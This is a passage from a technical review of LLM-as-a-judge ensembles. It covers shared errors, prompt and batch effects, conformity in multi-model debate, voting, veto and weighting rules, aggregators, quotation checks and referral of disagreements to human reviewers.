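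Dependability measures consistency, which does not guarantee correctness. The average of all 330 raters explained only 53% of the variance in the participants' own questionnaire scores, which can reflect symptoms never mentioned in the interview. The models were small and answered without reasoning first. Larger models ranked people better and varied less in how many they classified as depressed, so the effects may be weaker in the strongest current models.

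### Prompt effects compared with model effects

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, a model received a difficult question and its correct answer, and judged whether another model's answer was correct. The researchers tested 60 combinations of model, prompt detail and reasoning effort on 600 answers.

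The table shows the average difference when only one of these choices changes. Leniency is the share of a model's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Ambiguous items are the 47 on which fewer than 90% of the combinations agreed.

| Choice changed | Accuracy (points) | Leniency (points) | Verdicts changed, all items | Verdicts changed, ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the prompt | 0.4 | 18.1 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
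| Reasoning effort | 0.1 | 2.3 | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Model | 1.2 | 23.2 | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The choice of model mattered most, as in Lin's data, but the prompt affected leniency almost as much. Wrong answers accepted as correct made up 81.3% of errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one, which made nine of the ten models stricter. An ensemble that uses one prompt for all members would shift in the same way, although its accuracy would barely change.

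The accuracy figures also miss some shared errors. For 553 of the 600 answers, the reference label was the one that at least 90% of the combinations had produced, so a mistake made by nearly all the models counted as correct.

In a separate task, models rated how toxic or positive sentences were. Averaging the ratings of three models reduced the deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the models' deviations were independent and centred on zero, averaging would reduce them by about 42%, so the models' individual tendencies largely cancelled out. But the rating scale could push models in one direction. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, they overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a 7-point scale. Averaging models that all use this scale would not correct this error.

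### Cues that different models follow

A document can contain a cue that often accompanies the right label without being evidence for it. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) looked for such cues in three collections of depression interviews. They trained some models only on the participants' words and others only on the interviewers' words, using two very different designs, the long-input model Longformer and a graph-based model that relies on individual keywords.

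In five of six comparisons on development data, models given only the interviewer's words scored higher than models given only the participant's. On Italian interviews, Longformer's F1 was 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. The advantage was less consistent on separate test data. On DAIC-WOZ, Longformer scored 0.53 with the interviewer's words and 0.68 with the participant's, while the graph-based model did slightly better with the interviewer's.

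In the English interviews, the graph-based model relied mainly on three questions: how the person copes, whether they still go to therapy, and whether they find therapy useful. The interviewer's follow-up questions depend on earlier answers, so the script indirectly reveals something about the participant. A model that relies on these questions could miss a depressed person who has never sought treatment.

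This shortcut is probably a greater risk for models trained on labelled interviews than for models that only receive a prompt. When Lin gave the eleven language models only the interviewer's side, their median score for ranking people was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. But prompted models may use other cues. Among participants with equal questionnaire scores, more of Lin's raters classified the talkative ones as depressed, as they also did in 86 new interviews.

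Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, tested how the topic of a passage affects depression classifiers. A language model selected passages from each interview, some that discussed symptoms a lot and some that discussed them little. A text-based classifier's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-heavy passages than on the other passages from the same person. The estimate from a classifier based on the sound of the voice hardly changed (−0.004).

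Talk about symptoms is legitimate evidence of depression, so this result does not invalidate the text classifier. But an interviewer who spends longer on symptoms could push every text-based member towards "depressed". In another test, a classifier with an F1 of about 0.95 on its original Chinese interviews scored 0.27 on a different Chinese collection. It still ranked people in the new collection somewhat better than chance (0.67), so part of the loss came from a threshold that did not suit the new data.

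Models with different designs can follow the same cue because each has learned that it usually points to the correct label. If every member relies on a cue that matches the correct label in 80% of documents, any vote among them is wrong on the other 20%, as with Dietrich and List's jurors who share misleading evidence. Models may be more likely to follow the cue in a long document, where it can recur on every page while the passage that determines the label appears once, though none of these experiments tested that.

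*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of models often give the same wrong answers on grading tasks. On the 84 items where the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong, large language models repeated its answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often they gave that answer to similar items. Wrong reference labels may account for some of this overlap.

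### Other items in the same prompt

Users also save money by putting many separate items in one prompt, but the verdict on one item can change depending on the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 online comments for harm and grade 2,000 short student answers. Each prompt contained 25 randomly arranged items.

One student wrote that an organism's "optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grader marked the answer correct. Qwen3-4B also marked it correct when it was the only answer in the prompt, but gave it partial credit in two random batches and full credit in a third.

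Across the two tasks, moving items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions. Trivial edits, such as rewording the instruction or renaming the item labels, changed at most 8.4%. The models still ranked items in line with human labels about as well, so an accuracy test could miss the problem. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, a new batch changed 6% to 15% of decisions. For star ratings of reviews, an easier task, a new batch changed at most 3.9% of the smaller models' decisions.

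Voting over many batches removes only part of this effect because, like self-voting, it settles on the label the model usually gives. That label may differ from the one the model gives when it sees the item alone. Suppose a model labels a comment harmless when it is alone but harmful in 70% of random batches. One batch disagrees with the label given alone 70% of the time, while a majority vote over fifteen batches disagrees 95% of the time. If the comment is labeled harmful in only 30% of batches, the majority vote disagrees 5% of the time.

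Xie and Alanwar found that one batch disagreed with the single-item verdict on 16.0% of items on average, and the majority vote of fifteen batches disagreed on 12.6%. But the single-item verdict is not always better. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority matched the human label on more than half of the items where it differed from the single-item verdict.

The researchers also edited the model's output partway through to find out what caused the effect. Replacing the neighbouring texts with those of another batch changed 9% to 26% of decisions. Replacing only the model's earlier verdicts changed 7% to 23%. Verdicts already in a model's context can therefore influence its decisions about other items.

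### Members that read one another's verdicts

In a layered pipeline, each later model reads earlier verdicts on the same item it has to judge, which can turn separate errors into shared ones. In the earlier example of three independent members that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, and all three are wrong on 2.7% of documents. If the second and third members instead read the first one's verdict and copy it half the time, each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 72% of the time, and all three are wrong on 12.7% of documents.

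In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this influence with three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. Three copies of the same model answered each question separately, then read one another's answers and reasons and answered again. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the question just as many times but saw only their own earlier answers.

On questions where the copies initially disagreed, their three votes were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds of discussion. Without communication, they remained equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. In three-round discussions, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control. Compared with a simple vote on the first answers, accuracy rose by about one point for two models, and the result for the third was inconclusive.

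The copies often changed their answers before giving any reasons. When Qwen3.5-9B had to answer immediately after reading the other copies' responses, its answer already matched its later one in 65.4% of the cases where it changed its answer, compared with 22.3% in the control. An explanation from a model that has read other responses is therefore weak evidence that it checked the document independently. The other copies' reasons influenced Qwen about twice as much as their answers alone, so a detailed but mistaken explanation could mislead a model more than a mistaken label.

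Reading other answers can also correct errors. *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, a 2026 study of five-member debates, counted 487 cases in which a member adopted another's answer after seeing only the reasoning behind it.

Of these changes, 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and 36% from one wrong answer to another. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a more harmful case, in which a Ministral model abandoned 70% of its correct answers to hard arithmetic problems after seeing other copies' work.

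Whether communication helps may depend on how many members start with false information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to some members of a group. When only one member had it, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote, and on ethics questions it was worse by 0.07 to 0.12, because the misinformed member changed the answers of others that would have outvoted it. When most members had it, debate beat the vote by up to 0.24 for two of the models, because the informed minority could change the others' answers.

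### Which remedies work

The most direct way to correct a shift that raters share is to calibrate them on labelled cases. Lin used 40 labelled participants to set a separate threshold for each rater, so that each rater classified about as many of them as depressed as the questionnaire did. On the remaining participants, average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between raters fell from 40% to 20%. A majority vote of the calibrated raters was right 78% of the time. However, always answering "not depressed" would have been right 70% of the time, and the vote still found only 58% of the people above the questionnaire's threshold.

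Calibration has to match the documents being classified. When Lin subtracted each rater's average error on the original interviews from its scores on the new ones, the median share classified as depressed fell from 51% to 23%, although the correct share was 34%. A few dozen labels are also more useful for setting a threshold than for choosing among many similar systems. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 classifiers, and the one that did best in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test of 56 people.

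Hiding earlier verdicts is easy and preserves more independence, as the control condition in Batra and colleagues' experiment shows. Telling a model to ignore them is less reliable. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites evidence that such instructions do not remove the influence of a number in the prompt. It therefore favours changing the pipeline so that a model judges before it sees the earlier score. Users also need to check for verdicts left in the context by accident. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that an old score can remain as a tag on a revised document.

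Putting one item in each prompt removes the influence of other items. Reordering the batch and voting only reduces it; in Xie and Alanwar's tests, a vote over nine orderings cost nine times as much and still left 52% to 60% of the changes between batches. Separate prompts need not be very expensive when several questions concern the same document, because some providers charge a tenth of the normal price or less for text they have already stored. At a tenth, 25 separate questions about a 100,000-token novel would cost about as much as 3.4 readings at full price, ignoring the questions and any storage charge.

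The evidence for giving each member a different prompt is mixed. In the example with three members, the majority is wrong 11% of the time when the thresholds are 7, 10 and 13, compared with 77% when all three are 7. But if two wordings lower the threshold to 7 and the other leaves it at 10, the majority is wrong 55% of the time. In Lin's data, with eleven models and a single answer format, using five wordings instead of one raised dependability from 0.32 to 0.41.

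By contrast, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges' errors were as strongly correlated when their prompt styles differed as when they matched. Its judges chose the better of two responses shown in random order, so general leniency could not favour either one. This may be why varying the prompt helped less. Prompts can also differ in quality. Lin's raters ranked people less accurately with letters than with digits, so switching an ensemble member to letters just for variety would make its votes less accurate.

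Giving ensemble members different passages has the least support. In Lin's study, averaging scores from the participant's words alone and from the whole conversation raised dependability only from 0.53 to 0.55. Ishikawa and Duke's results suggest that a member given only passages with little talk of symptoms may vote "not depressed" for lack of evidence. Giving each member the complete document in a different order would avoid that risk, but LongNovel found that some layouts make several models less accurate, so each layout would need its own test.

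## When the vote overrules a correct minority, and which rules prevent it

A majority vote rescues a document when it corrects the best single member's wrong label, and harms one when it overrules that member's correct label. With three members and two possible labels, there are four outcomes:

| Best member | Other two members | Majority vote | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | At least one right | Right | None |
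| Right | Both wrong | Wrong | Harm |
| Wrong | Both right | Right | Rescue |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | Wrong | None |

The vote's gain over the best member is the share of documents it rescues minus the share it harms.

A correct minority is likely when the label depends on a passage that is easy to miss in a long document. Suppose a summary of a novel contains one error, and each of an ensemble's three members independently has a 40% chance of finding the passage that exposes it. A member that misses the passage answers "faithful". At least two members find it 35% of the time, so a majority vote catches the error less often than a single member would. Exactly one member finds it 43% of the time, and the other two then outvote it.

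### How often voting does harm

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every three-model ensemble from a pool of models on each of three benchmarks. MMLU-Pro uses exam questions, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. MuSiQue is closest to long-document work because each answer requires combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The last two rows of the table below are derived from the two rows above them.

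| | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembles tested | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Vote beat the best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Average change from best member | −3.7 points | −2.7 points | −7.1 points |
| Harm divided by rescue | 2.72 | 3.30 | 3.93 |
| Questions rescued, on average | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Questions harmed, on average | 5.9% | 3.9% | 9.5% |

In every ensemble, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed. The vote was usually still wrong on these questions because the third member was wrong too.

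Two features of the audit make voting look worse than it would be in careful use. It includes many mismatched ensembles, because the models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro could be anywhere from 40% to 92%. It also counts a vote as right only if at least two members are right. When the two wrong members give different answers, a real vote would be tied, and a user could settle the tie in favour of the best member. On MuSiQue, where models write their own answers, the audit's count is only a diagnostic, because it requires knowing which answers are correct. The counting rule makes no difference for a choice between "faithful" and "unfaithful", where two wrong members always agree.

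To remove the effect of luck, Kim also picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 16%, 13% and 3% of ensembles.

The audit also gives an exact formula for the gain of a three-member vote. Let *B* be the accuracy of the best member, *D* the average share of questions that two members both get wrong, and *F* the share that all three get wrong:

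gain = 1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*

The two cases in the earlier example differed only in *F*. The vote was 15 points worse than a single member when *F* was 0, and 15 points better when *F* was 0.15. So when pairs of members share a fixed number of errors, voting does the least harm if the shared errors fall on the same documents for every pair.

Choosing models that often disagree does not prevent the vote from overruling a correct minority. One common measure of diversity is the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly. In Kim's data, this measure's correlation with the models' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so choosing models by this measure mostly selects weaker ones.

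### Letting a minority decide

A veto rule lets a minority decide the outcome by lowering the number of votes needed for one label. Its value depends on whether members more often miss unfaithful summaries or wrongly flag faithful ones. The table below compares lenient members, which catch 40% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flag 10% of faithful ones, with strict members, which catch 90% and wrongly flag 60%. All members err independently within each class.

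| Flags needed for "unfaithful" | Lenient: caught | Lenient: false alarms | Lenient: balanced accuracy | Strict: caught | Strict: false alarms | Strict: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 78% | 27% | 76% | 99.9% | 94% | 53% |
| Two of three | 35% | 3% | 66% | 97% | 65% | 66% |
| All three | 6% | 0.1% | 53% | 73% | 22% | 76% |

Changing the threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other. A rule that lets a single member reject a summary scores about ten points higher than a majority vote when the members are lenient, but thirteen points lower when they are strict.

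*Beyond Consensus* applied a veto to judges known to be lenient. Fourteen models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

The study used the judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and compared the estimates with human experts' labels for six models. The largest error was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 14.8 for a majority vote and 2.8 for a veto rule, under which four rejections are enough to mark feedback invalid. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because only the veto's was calculated after the researchers repaired most of the missing or malformed verdicts. These made up about 9.7% of all verdicts, and the majority vote in effect counted them as rejections. On the repaired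 data, the majority vote's largest error was 4.8 points, so the veto itself reduced the error by only two points.

The veto was also much worse at classifying individual items than the 2.8-point figure suggests. It approved 95.5% of valid feedback but caught only 30.9% of invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. When 92.5% of feedback is valid, the veto wrongly approves about 5.2 items in every hundred and wrongly rejects about 4.2. These errors nearly cancel out in the estimated share of valid feedback, but the individual labels are still wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of invalid feedback and approved 83.8% of valid feedback. Its balanced accuracy was about 69%, compared with 63% for the veto. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

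Soria (2026), in *Model Diversity Over Model Size*, tested a unanimity rule on models that assigned categories too readily. Sixteen models from six providers assigned categories to 3,208 answers to open-ended survey questions. The rule kept a category only if every model in an ensemble chose it. On the most ambiguous categories, this cut the false positive rate from 50% to 3% and tripled precision. It brought no benefit on categories with clear criteria.

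Those gains probably meant losing some correct labels. If precision rose from 20% to 60%, for example, the ratio of correct to false labels rose sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5. Since false labels fell to 6% of their earlier number, correct labels must have fallen to about 36% of theirs. If precision instead rose from 25% to 75%, correct labels would have fallen to 54%.

Soria found that the benefit came from mixing providers, and that varying the temperature or using different model sizes from one family added nothing. But in the studies of shared error, mixing developers helped only a little. Mixing may help a unanimity rule more than a majority vote, because one dissenting model is enough to block a false label.

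At 100,000 tokens, the majority vote of LongNovel's older ensemble caught 19 of 50 unfaithful summaries and wrongly rejected one of 50 faithful ones. The published counts imply that a veto, which lets any one member reject a summary, would have caught at least 34 of the unfaithful summaries but wrongly rejected 17 or 18 of the faithful ones. That tradeoff might suit someone who can recheck every rejected summary. The newer ensemble did not generally accept summaries too readily, so it lacked the bias that a veto corrects.

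### Weighting members without reading their reasons

A user who knows how accurate each member is can weight the votes instead of changing the threshold. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the log-odds weights described earlier to any number of labels. If a member has accuracy *x* and there are *K* labels, its weight is

weight = ln((*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*))

Ai and colleagues' Optimal Weight rule weights each member's vote according to its accuracy and the number of labels. When there are two labels, a member that is right 40% of the time gets a weight of −0.41, because the label it rejects is more likely to be correct. With four labels, the same member gets +0.69, because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time. Ai and colleagues prove that no rule is more accurate, provided that members' errors are independent given the true label and that the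 order of the labels is shuffled.

A single accuracy figure treats wrongly approving a summary and wrongly rejecting one as the same mistake. The method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 keeps them apart by estimating a confusion table for each member, which records how often the member gives each label when each label is true. It needs no labelled documents:

1. Take the majority label of each document as a provisional answer.
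2. Use these answers to fill in each member's confusion table and to estimate how common each label is.
3. Calculate the probability of each label for each document from the members' votes and tables.
4. Fill in the tables again using these probabilities, and repeat until they stop changing.

LongNovel's older ensemble can illustrate the third step, because its true labels are known and the tables need no estimating. Half of the summaries are unfaithful, so the odds that a summary is unfaithful start at 1 to 1. Each verdict then multiplies the odds by the following amount:

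| Member | Answers "unfaithful" | Answers "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 18 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0.48 |

If only DeepSeek-v3 rejects a summary, the odds that the summary is unfaithful are 18 × 0.63 × 0.48, or about 5.5 to 1, so the rule labels it unfaithful, against the majority. If only Claude rejects it, the odds are about 0.8 to 1, and the rule accepts it, as the majority did. The rule gives more weight to a rejection from a model that seldom rejects anything. The multipliers of 18 and 19 are rough because each is based on one false alarm in 50 summaries.

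The calculation assumes that the members err independently within each class, which is doubtful for two models from the same developer. With three members and two labels, a user without labelled documents cannot test this assumption. The votes can form eight combinations, which give seven independent frequencies, and the method needs all seven to estimate two error rates per member and the share of unfaithful documents.

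Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) found no improvement from Dawid and Skene's method in *IFRS Compliance Verification*. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared paragraphs from companies' financial reports with paragraphs of the international accounting standards and labelled each pair "complied", "not complied" or "not applicable". Human analysts then labelled 8,837 pairs on which the models had disagreed. On these, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time and was right on only 18%.

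That one biased member pulled the vote below the best member. Gemini had a weighted F1 of 0.713 (the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is), while both the majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.671. Of eleven methods that use no human labels, the best gives each member a single reliability score and reached 0.722. Akasukpe and colleagues attribute the failure of Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates a confusion table for each member, to the small number of members. Shared errors may also have contributed, because three members choosing among three labels produce 26 independent vote frequencies, more than the 20 quantities the method must estimate.

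Ai and colleagues offer another rule for users who have no labelled documents, called Inverse Surprising Popularity. It uses only the patterns of agreement between members:

1. Over many documents, count how often each member gives a label when each other member gives a certain label.
2. For the document in question, use these counts to predict how many votes each label would get if the members had given different answers from the ones they gave.
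3. Choose the label whose actual votes exceed the prediction by the most.

Suppose two members are always right, two others guess at random between two labels, and the vote is tied at two each. The predicted number of votes is 1.67 for the correct label and 2.33 for the wrong one. The rule picks the correct label because it received more votes than predicted.

The rule in effect favors members that usually agree with each other, so it fails when they agree because they make the same mistakes. If the two guessing members were copies whose guesses always matched, they would agree as consistently as the two accurate members, and the rule could not distinguish the two pairs.

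Ai and colleagues combined GPT-4o with three smaller models. For Optimal Weight, they estimated each model's accuracy from patterns of agreement among the models, so neither of their rules in the table below required knowing the correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two responses | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
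| Exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who leaves a health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Both rules beat the vote on every task, and did so again with an ensemble of eight models that included two from each family. But the best member still beat both rules on the exam questions, and elsewhere they beat it by about half a point. These rules are most useful to someone who does not know which member is best.

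Weighting the votes can't change much when the members are about equally accurate. The error rates of Kohli's nine judges on MNLI ranged from 28% to 36%, so Optimal Weight would give the best judge a weight of 1.64 and the weakest 1.27. Weights this similar could reverse the result only in close votes, and no weights could correct the items that all nine judges got wrong.

### Aggregators that read the text or the reasons

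The most successful aggregator in Akasukpe and colleagues' study was a set of decision trees that received the three models' probabilities and a numerical representation of the two paragraphs. The researchers trained it on about 7,000 of the human-labelled pairs at a time and tested it on the rest. It had a weighted F1 of 0.817, about ten points above Gemini. A version that received only the probabilities scored 0.727, so most of the gain came from learning which model to trust on which kind of text. A perfect choice of model for each pair would have scored 0.949. Some test paragraphs came from the same company reports as training paragraphs, so the aggregator may do less well on reports from new companies.

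*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to decide when to overturn a majority vote. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 short questions on science, mathematics and common sense, then debated their answers for two rounds. The final vote was two to one in 686 cases, and the lone member was right in 175 of those (25.5%), so always siding with the minority would have given the wrong answer in the other 511.

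The classifier uses 22 features of the debate, such as who changed position, how often members endorsed each side, and how GPT-4o rated the reasoning. It corrected 39 wrong votes and overturned 9 correct ones, raising accuracy by 1.71 points out of a possible 10. When GPT-4o read the debates and made the decision instead, it corrected 70 wrong votes but overturned 94 correct ones, lowering accuracy by 1.37 points.

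The 1.71-point gain is probably optimistic, because He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of the six question sets using the same answers on which they report the result. With one threshold for all six, the best possible gain was 1.08 points. The method worked best on arithmetic, where it corrected 11 wrong votes and overturned no correct ones. Members can often identify a specific error in a calculation, but in a dispute about a novel, a member's detailed argument may rest on a passage it misread.

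A more structured approach is to find the step at which the members' arguments diverge. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, describe a system called AgentAuditor that does this as follows:

1. It divides each member's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree.
2. Where the tree branches, it shows a judging model the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch.
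3. The judging model chooses the better-supported branch, and the system continues along it to an answer.

Yang and colleagues trained the judging model on pairs of right and wrong branches, arranged so that the number of members behind a branch did not reliably show which was right. Accuracy on MuSiQue was 34.2%, compared with 29.8% for a majority vote and 30.5% for a judge that read the complete arguments side by side. On grade-school mathematics, AgentAuditor recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases where only a minority had it, and kept 97% of the answers that the majority had right. The members were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains on mathematics shrank to less than one point with the strongest of them.

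In 83% of the cases that the vote got wrong on MuSiQue, none of the members had the correct answer, so picking a different member's answer could not have helped. This figure is for free-text answers and would be lower if there were only two possible labels. But it suggests that when the evidence is spread over several passages, often none of the members manages to combine it.

An aggregator that writes its own answer can give one that no member gave. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to read eight solutions to a mathematics problem, all from the same solving model, and write a new one. On the 30 problems of a 2025 competition, a single solution was right 35.7% of the time, a majority vote 45.9% and the trained aggregator 50.0%. The aggregator scored only 46.1% when trained solely on problems where the majority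 was wrong, and reached 50.0% when the training set also included half as many problems where the majority was right.

Training the aggregator required tens of thousands of problems whose answers a program could check, and such problems are hard to obtain for court files or novels. The aggregator's ability to write a new answer is also less useful in classification. If all members label a summary "faithful", the only other answer is "unfaithful", and the aggregator would need evidence from the document to choose it.

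### Checking the passage behind a verdict

An aggregator that sees only the members' answers can lose much of what a document contains, as Kim found in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026). In one experiment, Qwen3.8-Flash answered each question three times, each time from a different set of source passages. GPT-5.6 Luna then combined the answers:

| What GPT-5.6 Luna received | FRAMES | MultiHopRAG |
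|---|---|---|
| The three answers only | 47.2% | 74.7% |
| All the passages only | 65.6% | 91.0% |
| The passages and the answers | 65.7% | 80.7% |

Both benchmarks require combining evidence from several sources. Aggregators did 16 to 18 points better when they read the passages than when they read the answers. On MultiHopRAG, Luna was ten points less accurate when shown both the answers and the passages than when shown the passages alone. The quality of Qwen's answers may explain part of the loss, but the results favour aggregators that read the evidence directly.

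For a long document, rereading everything costs as much as adding another member. A cheaper option is to have each member quote the passage it relies on and then check the quotation:

1. Each member returns a label, a word-for-word quotation and its location.
2. A program searches the document for the quotation and discards any verdict whose quotation does not occur there.
3. A model or a person reads the passage and the text around it, without seeing the vote, and decides whether it supports the label.
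4. A single "unfaithful" verdict wins if its passage really contradicts the summary.

Checking each objection would let one member overrule the others only when it has evidence. In the earlier example of lenient members, a one-vote veto caught 78% of unfaithful summaries and raised false alarms on 27% of faithful ones. Suppose a check upholds 90% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones, independently each time. The veto would then catch 74% of unfaithful summaries and raise false alarms on 6% of faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 84%, compared with 66% for a majority vote.

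Checking quotations works better for some errors than others. One passage is enough to show that an army had 40,000 men and not 70,000, but showing that events are in the wrong order takes at least two. In the novel with the nameless narrator, the passage about the grave does not make clear who is kneeling, so a checker who saw only that page could uphold the wrong verdict. A "faithful" verdict is hardest to check because no single quotation proves that the rest of the novel contains no contradiction, so the method mainly protects members that object.

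The 84% is only an illustration, and the full procedure remains largely untested on long documents. *When Models Disagree* (2026) applies part of it to public comments, including longer ones submitted as documents. Four models and a human annotator each gave a label and a short quotation for 40 comments. The study used the labels and quotations to examine how the readings differed and to direct human work to the comments where disagreement persisted. It did not set out to measure whether checking quotations makes labels more accurate.

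### Sending disagreements to a person

Referring disagreements to a person avoids deciding in advance whether the majority or the minority is right, but it can create a lot of work. Akasukpe and colleagues' three models disagreed on 44% of 20,000 pairs. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) simulated a similar system for sorting patients' messages by urgency, which accepted a label when two models agreed and referred the message otherwise. The system referred 32.0% to 42.7% of messages, depending on the pair of models.

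At such rates, referring long documents takes a lot of reviewers' time. A 100,000-token novel takes about five hours to read, so referring 400 of 1,000 novels would require 2,000 hours of reading. If reviewers instead spent five minutes per novel on the passages the members quoted, the 400 novels would take about 33 hours, but reviewers would miss evidence that no member had found.

People may also find these cases difficult. Three of Akasukpe and colleagues' analysts labelled the same 161 pairs, and all three agreed on only 81. That sample included every pair on which the three models had given three different labels, so it was probably harder than the average disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree much more on texts that also divide human coders. So some disagreements come from unclear labels rather than a member's mistake.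 *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to find the label definitions that experts should revise, and revising them could settle many similar cases at once.

Referral cannot catch errors that all members agree on. In the study of patient messages, all five pairs of models were unreliable when they agreed that a case needed urgent review by a clinician. The researchers recommend that people still review urgent and emergency cases even when the models agree. In the accounting study, nobody checked the 11,161 unanimous labels, so their accuracy is unknown. A user can estimate the error rate by having a person check a random sample of unanimous labels, but the sample must be fairly large. Finding no errors in 100 labels would show only that the true rate is probably below about 3%.
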